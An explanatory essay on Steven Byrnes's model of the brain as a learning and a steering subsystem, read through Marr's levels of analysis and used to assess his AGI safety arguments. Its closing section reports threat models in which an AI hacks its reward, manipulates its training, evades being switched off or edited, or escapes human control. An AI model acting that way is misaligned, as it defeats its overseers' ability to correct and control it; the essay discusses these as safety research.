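# Marr's levels of analysis and the division of the brain into a learner and a steerer

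## The model of the brain as a learner and a steerer

The learning-and-steering model is a hypothesis that the brains of humans and other vertebrates have two parts. The larger part is of no use to the animal at first and acquires its abilities by learning. The smaller part has abilities that evolution built in, and one of its jobs is to send the larger part rewards and other signals that shape what it learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial intelligence, gave the model its present form and named the two parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. He thinks engineers may one day use the brain's principles to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. He studies the brain to learn beforehand what would make such a machine safe or dangerous.

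Byrnes (2022), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem. This subsystem is mainly the cortex (the folded outer sheet), the striatum beneath it and the cerebellum at the back of the head. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the middle of the brain, and the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord.

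### A tree and a hawk

Byrnes gives the smell of one particular tree as an example of something an animal can only learn. No animal is born with a detector for that smell, because evolution works over many generations and the tree was not there for them. A dog that passes the tree every day can still learn to recognize it. According to the model, the dog's cortex learns and stores patterns in its sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, until one of them corresponds to that tree.

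A mouse that had to learn by trial and error that a dark shape growing overhead may be a hawk would seldom survive the first trial. Researchers imitate the hawk with a black disc that expands quickly on a screen, a test that *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* (2024) credits to Yilmaz and Meister. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, showed the disc to mice that had never seen one. It grew from 0.2 to 40 degrees of visual angle in half a second, and four-week-old mice ran for shelter in about 66 per cent of trials. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* (2023), mice fled in 42 of 56 trials when the disc was overhead, typically in less than half a second, and in 36 of 68 when it came from the side. The neurons responsible are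 in the superior colliculus, a visual centre at the top of the brainstem. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found two groups of these neurons, one on a pathway for running and the other on a pathway for freezing.

Byrnes describes this as a bird detector wired directly to a running-away circuit, both in the brainstem. That is roughly right, but the biology is more complicated. Eleven of twelve 16-day-old mice did not run from the disc. Narushima and colleagues also kept some mice in the dark for a week before testing them at four weeks old. These mice fled in 22 per cent of trials, compared with 54 per cent for mice kept under normal lighting, and more often froze instead. So experience adjusts even this reaction, which is compatible with the model because Byrnes grants that hardwired circuits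 may contain a few adjustable settings. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (2015) reports that damage to the amygdala blocked the full range of defensive responses to the overhead shape. That is harder to reconcile with his description, because he puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem.

According to Byrnes, the mouse couldn't use its visual cortex to spot the hawk because the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons should trigger the response. The cortex may well come to store a pattern for expanding dark shapes, but which neurons store it depends on the course of learning. He argues that vertebrates therefore process the same sights twice, once in the superior colliculus, where evolution can link a fixed cue to a fixed response, and once in the visual cortex, where the animal can learn patterns its ancestors never encountered.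 David Linden, in his book *The Accidental Mind*, treats the duplication as clumsy design. Byrnes replies that he would deliberately put two sensory systems into an AGI.

### Parameters, initialization and reward

Much of the model's vocabulary comes from machine learning. An artificial neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Changing the parameters changes the output the network gives for the same input. Training means changing them step by step so that the outputs improve by some measure. The initialization is the set of parameter values before training. Engineers usually choose these values at random, so an untrained network produces noise. In a brain, the usual candidates for parameters are the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons, although Byrnes notes that neuroscientists dispute this.

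He describes a system that starts out this way as learning from scratch. Its first outputs are of no use to the organism, and they become useful only through learning within the organism's lifetime. Such a system need not be simple or empty, because it must have a learning rule and a wiring plan before it can start learning.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the system's parameters so that behaviour that tends to bring higher rewards becomes more frequent. The rule that computes the reward is called the reward function, and it can be very short. Chen and Macosko, in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. At checkmate, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. The reward function contains nothing about openings, sacrifices or king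 safety, and AlphaZero arrived at its strategies because they led to wins.

In the model, the brain's reward function belongs to the Steering Subsystem and is much longer than AlphaZero's. Pain lowers the reward, and eating when hungry raises it. Byrnes calls the components of this function innate drives and traces every human motive back to them, including compassion and the sense of justice. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who restated the model for general readers in the magazine Asterisk, explains that evolution could not simply have rewarded survival and offspring, because those results come too late to teach a young animal anything. Evolution instead supplied intermediate rewards for food and warmth, and also for play and exploration, whose benefits come only later.

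A goal differs from an innate drive in that it also depends on concepts formed in the Learning Subsystem. In one of Byrnes's examples, a person badly wants to get out of debt, but the hypothalamus has no concept of debt. How a circuit without that concept can come to react to debt is one of the harder problems for the theory. Byrnes proposes, as Marblestone explains it, that some circuits in the Learning Subsystem learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, which links the Steering Subsystem's fixed reactions to learned concepts.

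The Steering Subsystem also does more than supply rewards, and this other work need not involve the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem's contents to the tax rules in accounting software, which a programmer has to write out one special case at a time. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold, and another contracts particular muscles and releases particular hormones to cause vomiting. Chen and Macosko use the example of swallowing, which requires a brainstem circuit to fire dozens of head muscles in the right order while tracking breathing, so that food stays out of the windpipe.

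### One kind of learner, many kinds of animal

Byrnes thinks that squirrel and human cortexes run broadly similar learning algorithms, and that each learns to do things that suit its own species mostly because of the signals it receives. In his admittedly oversimplified picture, the squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts in the autumn, while the human brainstem sends one for gaining social status. Marblestone suggests that beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. Byrnes draws a parallel with game-playing programs, where the same learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on what its programmers feed it.

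The chess and Go example doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, however, because a win can count as +1 in both games. The games also differ in the board, the legal moves and what it takes to win, and Byrnes accordingly lists the sensory data alongside the reward signal when he gives the example. What a squirrel learns likewise depends on its paws, its nose and the trees it lives among, as well as on its rewards. The size of the learner also matters. The telencephalon, a division of the brain that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs, and Byrnes infers from such figures that flexible intelligence requires a very large Learning Subsystem. Changing a frog's rewards would not give it human abilities. The claim is only that, for a learner of a certain size,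 in a certain body and place, rewards do much to determine what it becomes good at and what it tries to bring about.

### From "old brain" to Steering Subsystem

Two-part pictures of the brain have a poor reputation, largely because of the "triune brain", a mistaken theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. It held that a reptilian core evolved first, then a "limbic system" around it, and finally the neocortex (the six-layered cortex of mammals) on top. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three layers.

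Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer who turned to brain theory, kept two of the layers. The first chapter of his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) is titled "Old Brain—New Brain". For Hawkins, the new brain is the neocortex, which learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own, while motives such as hunger and greed come from the old brain below it. Byrnes says that Hawkins's writings helped lead him to his own view, but Byrnes dropped the idea that one part is older. He thinks that early vertebrates had simple versions of both parts, and that fruit flies also have a structure that learns from scratch.

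Drawing on machine learning, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) proposed in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that the brain, like an artificial network, adjusts itself to optimise cost functions. A cost function is a quantity that training is meant to reduce, so a reward with its sign reversed can serve as one. They argued that evolution had given the brain many cost functions, which differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up. For example, an infant's visual system might work first on simple contrasts and a little later on faces. A duckling stores a template of its parent and then uses the template to set itself targets while it learns other skills, such as foraging. Marblestone still held this view at the end of 2025, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into cost functions.

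Byrnes's first full outline, *My computational framework for the brain* (2020), used the terms "neocortex" and "subcortex". These are anatomical names, but they fitted only loosely, because he counted the hippocampus and several other structures as part of the neocortex subsystem. He listed the claim that the neocortex starts as a "blank slate" as a separate principle, the third of seven. By 2022, when he published the series that introduced the present names, learning from scratch had become the test for whether a part of the brain belonged to the Learning Subsystem.

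He revised the series in January 2026. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he expects agreement from connectionist modellers, who explain thought by learning in networks of simple units, and strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains innate modules. Other researchers have begun to use the terms. Chen and Macosko, who thank Byrnes for the idea, use them to explain why the hypothalamus and brainstem contain so many more types of neuron than the cortex does.

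### A definition and a list

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2022), Byrnes defines learning from scratch broadly enough to include a randomly initialized network and even a blank flash drive, so the concept is not specific to brain tissue. He then lists which brain regions he believes do and do not learn this way. He summarizes the hypothesis as "certain types of algorithms are only in certain parts of the brain".

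That sentence contains two claims. The functional claim is that the brain has one component that learns from scratch and another that does not, which steers the first, wherever the two are located. The anatomical claim is about where in the brain those roles are carried out.

Either claim could be false while the other is true. Byrnes says he would not be surprised to find some small cluster of cells in his learning regions that produces useful behaviour without having learned it. He would then have to redraw his map, but the brain would still contain a learner and a steerer. He has redrawn it before, in 2024, when he took a region called the pallidum out of the Learning Subsystem without changing the definition. Conversely, the map could be perfect, with the cortex learning everything it does and the hypothalamus learning nothing. The brain would still have no steerer if signals from the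 hypothalamus and brainstem had little influence on what the cortex learns.

Chen and Macosko call the line between the subsystems "computational rather than phylogenetic", meaning that it depends on what the parts compute, not when they evolved. But their evidence is a count of cell types in each brain region. Many of the biological objections to the model also concern regions, specifically what is already wired at birth and which structure does what. An AGI would have no hypothalamus or cortex, only code that might play the same roles. When Byrnes reasons from the brain to such a machine, does his argument depend on the claim about what the parts compute, or on the claim about which regions do it?

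## Marr's three levels of analysis and the place of anatomy

In 1969 David Marr, a British neuroscientist, proposed that the cerebellum is a large and rather simple memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells, its output neurons, can learn more than 200 patterns. A decade later he still thought something like this might be correct, but the theory had disappointed him because it was little help in programming a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a very large memory, but didn't explain why or specify what the memory should contain.

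Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT to work on vision. He concluded that neuroscientists had been describing cells without analysing the problem the cells were solving. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any information-processing machine. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why solving it that way is appropriate. The name is unfortunate, because the steps of a computation belong to the algorithmic level, which covers the representations and procedure the machine uses. The implementational level covers how a physical device realises them.

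### The cash register

Marr's example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout. The computational level has to explain both what the register does, which is add, and why it adds the prices rather than, say, multiplying them. Marr gets the explanation from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. A shopper who buys an item and then returns it for a refund should have spent nothing.

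Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong. A register that cubed the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would satisfy every one of the rules but charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. The theorem also needs a rule that any number of one-cent items costs that number of cents. With this rule the argument works as he intended, and we can work out what the machine has to compute from shoppers' expectations, without examining its parts.

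At the algorithmic level, the designer chooses a way to write numbers and a procedure for adding them. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The notation affects which procedures are practical. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and multiplication is much harder in Roman numerals than in the other two. The notation also affects which properties of a number are easy to see, such as whether it is a power of ten in decimal or a power of two in binary.

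A cash register and a child with a pencil differ at the implementational level. The child may carry digits exactly as the register does, but the register uses wires and transistors. Marr's favourite example is a tic-tac-toe machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It uses a standard algorithm that cannot lose, which many people have also programmed on ordinary computers.

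### Loose coupling, and where anatomy goes

Marr describes the levels as "coupled, but only loosely". Many algorithms can usually solve the same problem, and one algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, but the hardware makes some algorithms more attractive than others. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) illustrates this with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory would use the fast Fourier transform. An engineer with a laser and photographic plates would get the same result with an optical method that handles the whole signal in parallel. Brains tend to use parallel methods for a similar reason. They have roughly ten thousand times as many connections as neurons, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates.

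Marr and Poggio (1976) originally listed four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*: computation, algorithm, mechanisms and hardware. Mechanisms included adders, multipliers and memories, while hardware included transistors, neurons and synapses. *Vision* merges mechanisms and hardware into the implementational level, which therefore covers facts as different as the kinds of memory circuit in the brain and the chemistry of a synapse.

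Marr writes that neuroanatomy is "clearly tied principally to the third level", the level of implementation, and he puts synaptic mechanisms and nerve impulses there too. He thinks that recordings from neurons also belong mostly to this level. They can help show which representations the brain uses, but he urges extreme caution in drawing such inferences. Experiments on what people perceive bear more directly on the algorithm. Such experiments convinced him and Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision, which combines the views from the two eyes into a sense of depth. They replaced the algorithm but kept their computational theory.

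The word "principally" allows for exceptions, and Marr made one himself. In 1973 he heard the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington describe patients with damage to the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. Those with damage on the right could recognise a water pail from the side and say what it was for, but when shown the pail from above, they denied that it was a pail. Those with damage on the left often could not name an object or state its use, yet they could convey that they saw its shape correctly, even from an odd angle. Marr concluded that the brain stores an object's shape in a different place from its use, and that the two are therefore different kinds of representation. This is an inference from anatomy to the algorithmic level. But it is supported by the fact that patients can lose either ability and keep the other, so Marr could have drawn the same conclusion if the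 left and right sides had been reversed.

Marr assigns anatomy to the implementational level, so Byrnes makes implementational claims when he lists the brain regions in each subsystem. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch doesn't depend on implementation, since a flash drive can satisfy it.

### Predicting reward, at all three levels

Niv and Langdon (2016), in *Reinforcement learning with Marr*, write that many researchers see reinforcement learning as the "poster child" for Marr's scheme. The learning-and-steering model also relies on reinforcement learning more than on any other part of machine learning. One of the basic methods of reinforcement learning is temporal-difference learning, in which a learner learns to predict reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it, drawing on psychologists' studies of conditioning.

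At the computational level, the problem is to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation the learner can be in. A rat in a new arena needs such estimates because a corridor with no food in it may lead to food. Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the value V of a situation is the expected total of

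r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away contributes 0.81. Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, explains why this is a sensible quantity to predict. Theorists first introduced discounting to keep the sum finite, but it also fits the preference of people and animals for earlier rewards, and it is equivalent to assuming a constant chance at every step that the task will end.

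The algorithm follows from a property of correct values. The value of the present situation must equal the reward received now plus γ times the value of the situation that comes next, on average. If the two sides differ, the estimate is wrong, and the learner can correct it by a fraction of the difference:

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here r is the reward just received, V′ is the estimated value of the next situation, and α (alpha) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is the reward prediction error. The learner doesn't need the probabilities of the outcomes, because it samples the outcomes through experience.

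Suppose a monkey gets juice worth 1 in some situation and nothing of value follows. Then r = 1 and V′ = 0. The estimate starts at V = 0, and α is 0.1. On the first visit the error is 1, and V rises to 0.1. On the second visit the error is 0.9, and V rises to 0.19. On the third visit V rises to 0.271. The steps keep shrinking, and V passes 0.9 on the twenty-second visit.

Suppose a flash of light always comes one step before the juice but brings no reward of its own. On the first trial the light's value stays at 0, because the juice situation that follows is still worth 0 when the monkey reaches it. On the second trial the juice situation is worth 0.1, so with γ at 0.9 the light's value rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. The prediction thus moves back in time from the juice to the cue that precedes it. An older rule, the Rescorla–Wagner model, also bases learning on surprise, but it cannot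 explain how a cue gains value by predicting another cue. Niv gives money as an everyday example, because people value it for the food and shelter it predicts.

At the implementational level, the usual candidate for the prediction error is dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, release in the striatum and elsewhere. After long training, the update gives the juice situation a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9. The juice then causes no error, because 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The light still causes an error of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, because it comes without warning, after a situation of no value. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1. Recordings from monkeys fitted these predictions. Byrnes recounts in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* that the trained animals showed a burst of dopamine at the light and none at the juice, and that when the juice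 was withheld, dopamine fell below its usual level at the moment the juice was due. Peter Dayan and Read Montague saw that these were the errors of temporal-difference learning, and the resulting 1997 paper became a cornerstone of the field.

The match now looks less exact. Langdon (2018) reviews findings that dopamine errors reflect features of an expected outcome other than the amount of reward. Vijay Namboodiri, a guest on Brain Inspired's podcast episode about dopamine, *BI 194 Vijay Namboodiri & Ali Mohebi*, has written that alternative theories are needed. If dopamine carries some other signal, the brain may use a different algorithm, or it may use this one but send the error by other means. Animals would still benefit from predicting reward in either case.

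### Changing one level at a time

The juice example is simple enough to alter at one level while the other two stay as they were.

The physical form is the easiest to change. Anyone can work through the update with a pencil and get 0.1 and then 0.19, the same values the monkey's synapses reach if the dopamine account is right. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, has no dopamine but uses a version of the same rule that assigns values to actions.

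A second algorithm, with the same goal and still worked out in pencil, takes a plain average of all the rewards so far. Its prediction is 1 after the first visit and stays there. A third procedure starts from a known table of what follows what and how much reward it brings, and it reaches 1 before any visit. All three procedures reach the right value in this case, and a learner that has finished learning may behave the same way whichever one it used. For this reason, Niv considers neural recordings essential for choosing between models of learning. Evidence about the implementation can therefore settle a question about the algorithm, if the rival algorithms predict different signals.

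Changing the goal means changing what the learner is supposed to predict. If the juice is scored as −1 while the update rule and the synapses stay the same, the estimate goes to −0.1 and then to −0.19, and an animal that acted on it would avoid the juice. An observer could not have told from the learning rule or the tissue whether the animal would seek the juice or avoid it. In Byrnes's model, the Steering Subsystem supplies this score, so the reward function is part of the definition of the learner's problem. The circuits that compute the reward have their own algorithm and physical form.

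### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Neuroscientists also use "level" for size. Molecules make up cells, cells make up circuits, and circuits make up regions. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis for Explaining Information-Processing*, call these levels of organisation, where a whole is at a higher level than its parts. Marr's levels of analysis are instead different kinds of question about the same system, and none is part of another.

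In *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir use a logic gate to show the difference between implementing something and being part of it. A computer may treat any voltage between 0 and 5 as the digit 0 and any voltage between 5 and 10 as the digit 1. The voltages implement the digits but are not parts of them. Implementation is a mapping from the states of an abstract system to the states of a physical one. A transistor, by contrast, is part of a circuit, which is part of a processor.

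A brain region is therefore no closer to the computational level than a molecule is. Both are physical, and a claim about either can be purely implementational. Temporal-difference learning in the brain, for example, raises several implementational questions: which neurons broadcast the error, whether they do so by brief bursts and dips or by the slowly varying background level of dopamine (the evidence favours the bursts and dips), what changes in a synapse when a value is updated, and which region contains those synapses. Answering the question about region may leave the others open. A researcher could know that the values are stored in the striatum without knowing what physical change stores them, or could understand the chemistry of that change without knowing all the places where it happens.

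The opposite mistake is to assume that the computational level is about the clever parts of the brain and the implementational level about the primitive ones. Bechtel and Shagrir's main example comes from the brainstem. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, a network in two small clusters of brainstem neurons converts signals for how fast the eye should turn sideways into signals for where the eye should be. An eye that turns at 20 degrees a second for half a second has moved 10 degrees. Position is the sum of velocity over time, or its integral, so the network has to integrate. This is a full computational-level explanation in Marr's sense, because it covers both what the network computes and why, and it applies to circuitry of the kind that Byrnes assigns to the Steering Subsystem. It doesn't depend on the names of the two clusters. Byrnes's two subsystems are parts of a brain, and each can be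 analyzed at all three of Marr's levels.

A part of a system can also be analysed as a system in its own right. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) treat the network that processes DQN's screen images as an implementational detail of the whole program, then analyse that network separately, with its own goal, algorithm and implementation. Whether something is implementational therefore depends on which system is being analysed, and two people arguing about the brain can misunderstand each other if one means the whole animal and the other means its cortex.

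### Is the scheme any good?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether Marr's three levels are useful. At a symposium in Marr's memory in 2019, Máté Lengyel defended them and Jonathan Pillow attacked them, and the *Journal of Physiology* published both cases in 2024. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel argues that the scheme is still valuable some forty years on. He favours a pluralist version that extends it to present-day work, according to University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*.

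Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework for neuroscience*, grants that Marr's book did much for theoretical work on vision, and says that he grew up revering the levels. His first complaint is that Marr favours the computational level and tells researchers to start there. Starting there has worked for easy problems. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had found circuits that might do it. The approach failed for object recognition. Marr's own vision algorithms were unsuccessful, and programs that learn from huge sets of images overtook them. Physiologists also discovered things that no computational-level theory had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

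Pillow is probably right about research strategy. But one can sort claims by level without believing that any level comes first. The failure of Marr's theory of vision also doesn't show that he was wrong to distinguish a problem from a procedure for solving it.

His other two complaints are bigger problems for anyone who wants to sort things by level. He doubts that the levels separate cleanly in a brain. A digital computer's program is separate from its chip, but in a neural network the pattern of connections may itself be the computation. He also finds the number of levels arbitrary. Marr and Poggio had four, *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (Poggio, 2012) added learning and evolution at the top, and others have proposed two levels. Pillow thinks one could argue for placing a recurrent neural network, whose outputs feed back into it, at any of Marr's three levels.

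The way people classify DQN is good evidence for this complaint. Hamrick and Mohamed put its network architecture at the implementational level. Richard Cooper and David Peebles cite the same analysis in their entry on levels of analysis in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, but they put the architecture at the algorithmic level. Both choices are defensible. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) say in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels.

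Ku and colleagues nevertheless use all three levels, though their best example needs only the top one. Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text. From that goal alone, researchers predicted that such models would do better when the right answer is a common string of words or digits, even in tasks where its frequency should not matter. They did not need to know how the models work inside or what chips they run on. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, and 17 per cent when it was 29, which is less common in writing.

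The boundary around the computational level is fairly firm, but the one between algorithm and implementation is soft. Brains are networks, so the soft boundary matters for the learning-and-steering model. Bechtel and Shagrir suggest a way to draw it. They describe circuits in which two components inhibit each other. Such a circuit can work as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped to a much lower level. Because this works whether the components are genes or something else, the arrangement is a principle of design and belongs to the algorithmic level, unlike the material of the components. One can apply this distinction by imagining a brain circuit copied into software. Facts that the copy must reproduce to solve the problem in the same way are algorithmic, including which unit connects to which. Facts that it can leave out, such as the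 circuit's position in the skull, are implementational. People will disagree about how much a copy has to reproduce, but that is at least a definite question.

Marr recommended using his levels to judge objections. Critics in his day often said that a computer could never do what a brain does, because brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time. He answered that this is a difference between algorithms and gives no reason to think a computer cannot perform the same tasks, since anything programmed in parallel can be rewritten as a series of steps. Hamrick and Mohamed respond similarly to the complaint that DQN, when it plays the game Breakout, has no real idea what a ball or a paddle is. If the complaint is about the goal, DQN's designers set it the goal of scoring points, not of knowing about objects, and they could change that goal. If the complaint is about the network, a network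 better suited to representing objects may resolve it, but that change would not satisfy a critic who meant the goal.

When Byrnes moved the pallidum out of the Learning Subsystem, he changed only an implementational claim. A discovery that the cortex makes no use of prediction errors would be an objection to the algorithm, wherever the errors were supposed to come from. The levels are only loosely coupled, but anatomy can still rule out an algorithm as an account of the brain. If an algorithm requires a signal to get from one population of neurons to another, and anatomists show that no route exists, then the brain doesn't use that algorithm, although an engineer could still build it.

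## What the model is used to infer about artificial general intelligence

Engineers need not copy the brain's algorithms, so a discovery about the brain matters for AGI only if it weakens something that people infer from the brain. Byrnes draws three such inferences. He argues that the aims of a brain-like AGI will depend on a reward function that its programmers must write but do not yet know how to write safely. He predicts that researchers may reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithms fairly soon, because these are much simpler than what they learn. He also proposes finding out how the brain produces human social drives, such as compassion, and building equivalents into the machine.

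He expects a brain-like AGI to be a kind of reinforcement learner that nobody has invented yet. It would learn to predict the results of its actions and how much reward they will bring, and use both predictions to plan.

### The reward argument

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes asks what code programmers should write if they want an AGI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The AGI would store its knowledge of the world in huge data structures that it built during training, holding everything from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for a certain type of maths problem. No person put the entries there, so none are labelled. Early in training, there may be no pattern among them that stands for Alzheimer's disease. Late in training there is one, but the programmers don't know which it is.

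The claim that the world model is unlabelled belongs to the algorithmic level because it concerns the system's representations and how the system acquires them. The claim follows from learning from scratch, and it holds for any large network that starts from random parameters. An AGI that started this way would have an unlabelled world model even if the human cortex turned out to contain a good deal of innate knowledge.

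Byrnes's next premise is that what the system tries to do depends on signals from outside the world model. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he imagines training AlphaZero on the board game Reversi with a reward of −1 for winning and +1 for losing. This small change to the code would make it superhuman at losing. This premise belongs to the computational level, because the reward function defines the problem the learner has to solve.

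Hawkins accepts that the learner has no goals of its own and concludes that there is little to fear. As Byrnes paraphrases him in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, the cortex is like a map on a table, and Hawkins wants to reverse-engineer only the cortex. Byrnes answers that nobody plans to build only a cortex. An AGI that does anything will also have something that acts as the Steering Subsystem, and the AGI's safety depends on how people build that part.

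The reward function doesn't completely determine an AGI's aims, however. Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Byrnes points out, in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), that their reward function would score the drug as good, while their learned estimate of value scores it as bad. They refuse because they use the learned estimate when they plan. Some alcoholics even take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. An AGI could also edit its reward function, which its programmers might not want. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* lists other ways an AGI's aims can diverge from its reward function, including rewards that fit several different aims and an AGI that manipulates its own training. So programmers need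 both a good reward function and training that turns it into the aim they intended.

Byrnes's third premise, also at the algorithmic level, is that programmers can't write a reward function that refers to the AGI's own concept of curing Alzheimer's disease, just as the genome can't refer to concepts that an animal will learn. If they could, they could write a much better reward function. One remedy would be to inspect the trained system and find the concept. Byrnes supports such research but doubts that it will be enough. Some of what the system knows may be impossible to put into words, as a charismatic salesperson's knowledge often is. There would be millions of entries to examine, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A firm that kept stopping its AGI to examine it would also lose out to a careless competitor that ran its AGIs at full speed.

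The remaining premise is that the obvious reward functions produce unintended aims. Byrnes gives the example of a machine-learning researcher who has to build an AI that increases a bank balance. The researcher will almost certainly write a reward function that includes the balance. Byrnes thinks this would work until the AI became competent enough to find other ways of raising the number, such as borrowing money or hacking into the bank's website. He thinks an AGI with this drive might secretly want to escape human control and kill everyone, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help it keep the balance growing.

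This premise is about engineering and doesn't depend on any level of analysis of the brain. There is good evidence for its mild version. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI learned to collect points by going in circles instead of finishing the course. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

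Researchers handle such failures by training the system, watching what it does, then changing the reward and retraining it. Byrnes grants that this works well today, but he expects it to stop working once an AI can foresee that its programmers may switch it off or edit it. The AI will then look for ways to get around them, much as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than the evidence for failures like the one in the boat race, because it concerns more capable systems.

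The reward argument would be just as strong if the brain computed its rewards in the cerebellum. Byrnes needs the brain mainly as an example. It is the only uncontroversial case of general intelligence, and he thinks it works by reinforcement learning on a learned world model, so he expects a machine could work that way too. He acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, partly because they disagree about how broadly to define it. To weaken the argument, a critic would have to show that a capable learner gets its aims from somewhere other than its rewards, or that programmers can specify the right aims.

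### The difficulty forecast

Byrnes argues that most of the brain's complexity is in what an adult brain has learned, which engineers would not have to design. This is his reply to the many people who assume that brain-like AGI is centuries away because the brain is so complicated. He compares the brain to an artificial network that recognises images. Pictures of what the network's individual neurons respond to show a bewildering variety of detail, which a comparatively simple learning algorithm found without anyone designing it.

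Byrnes gives two further reasons to expect simple algorithms in the brain. First, a system that learns many different things has to rely on regularities that turn up everywhere, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things. Second, humans invented quantum mechanics, which has nothing to do with the conditions their ancestors evolved in. Byrnes can imagine a general-purpose learner doing this, but not a system made of many special-purpose parts.

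The wiring plan may be less simple. Byrnes cites a study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguished 180 areas in the human cortex. He expects engineers to copy the details they need from the neuroscience literature and to do without many others. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and some people born without a cerebellum live independently and hold a job. Byrnes assigns the cerebellum to the Learning Subsystem, so engineers might be able to leave out that part, which is about a tenth of the brain's volume.

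The difficulty forecast compares the learning procedure with the representations it produces, both at the algorithmic level. For the brain, this comparison helps only if the learner starts with little useful content. If evolution had built thousands of abilities into the cortex, and general intelligence needed them, engineers would have to reverse-engineer those abilities too. Evidence that the cortex is wired before experience therefore counts more against the difficulty forecast than against the reward argument. But innate wiring that only speeds up learning would barely weaken the forecast, because engineers could compensate with more training.

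A simple algorithm can also take a long time to find. Byrnes accepts this, and says that understanding the learning parts of the brain well enough might take five, twenty or a hundred years. He allows only a couple more years for scaling up, debugging and training. When he has to name a range, he says superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but that it could take more or less time. The forecast is too imprecise to be much use as a timetable, but it gives a reason not to assume that we have centuries, which is all he uses it for.

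### Copying human social drives

Engineers would also have to build something that plays the role of the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes sorts its possible ingredients into three categories. Category A contains whatever an AGI needs to become intelligent. Category B contains everything else in the human Steering Subsystem, and Category C contains anything programmers might invent that humans don't have.

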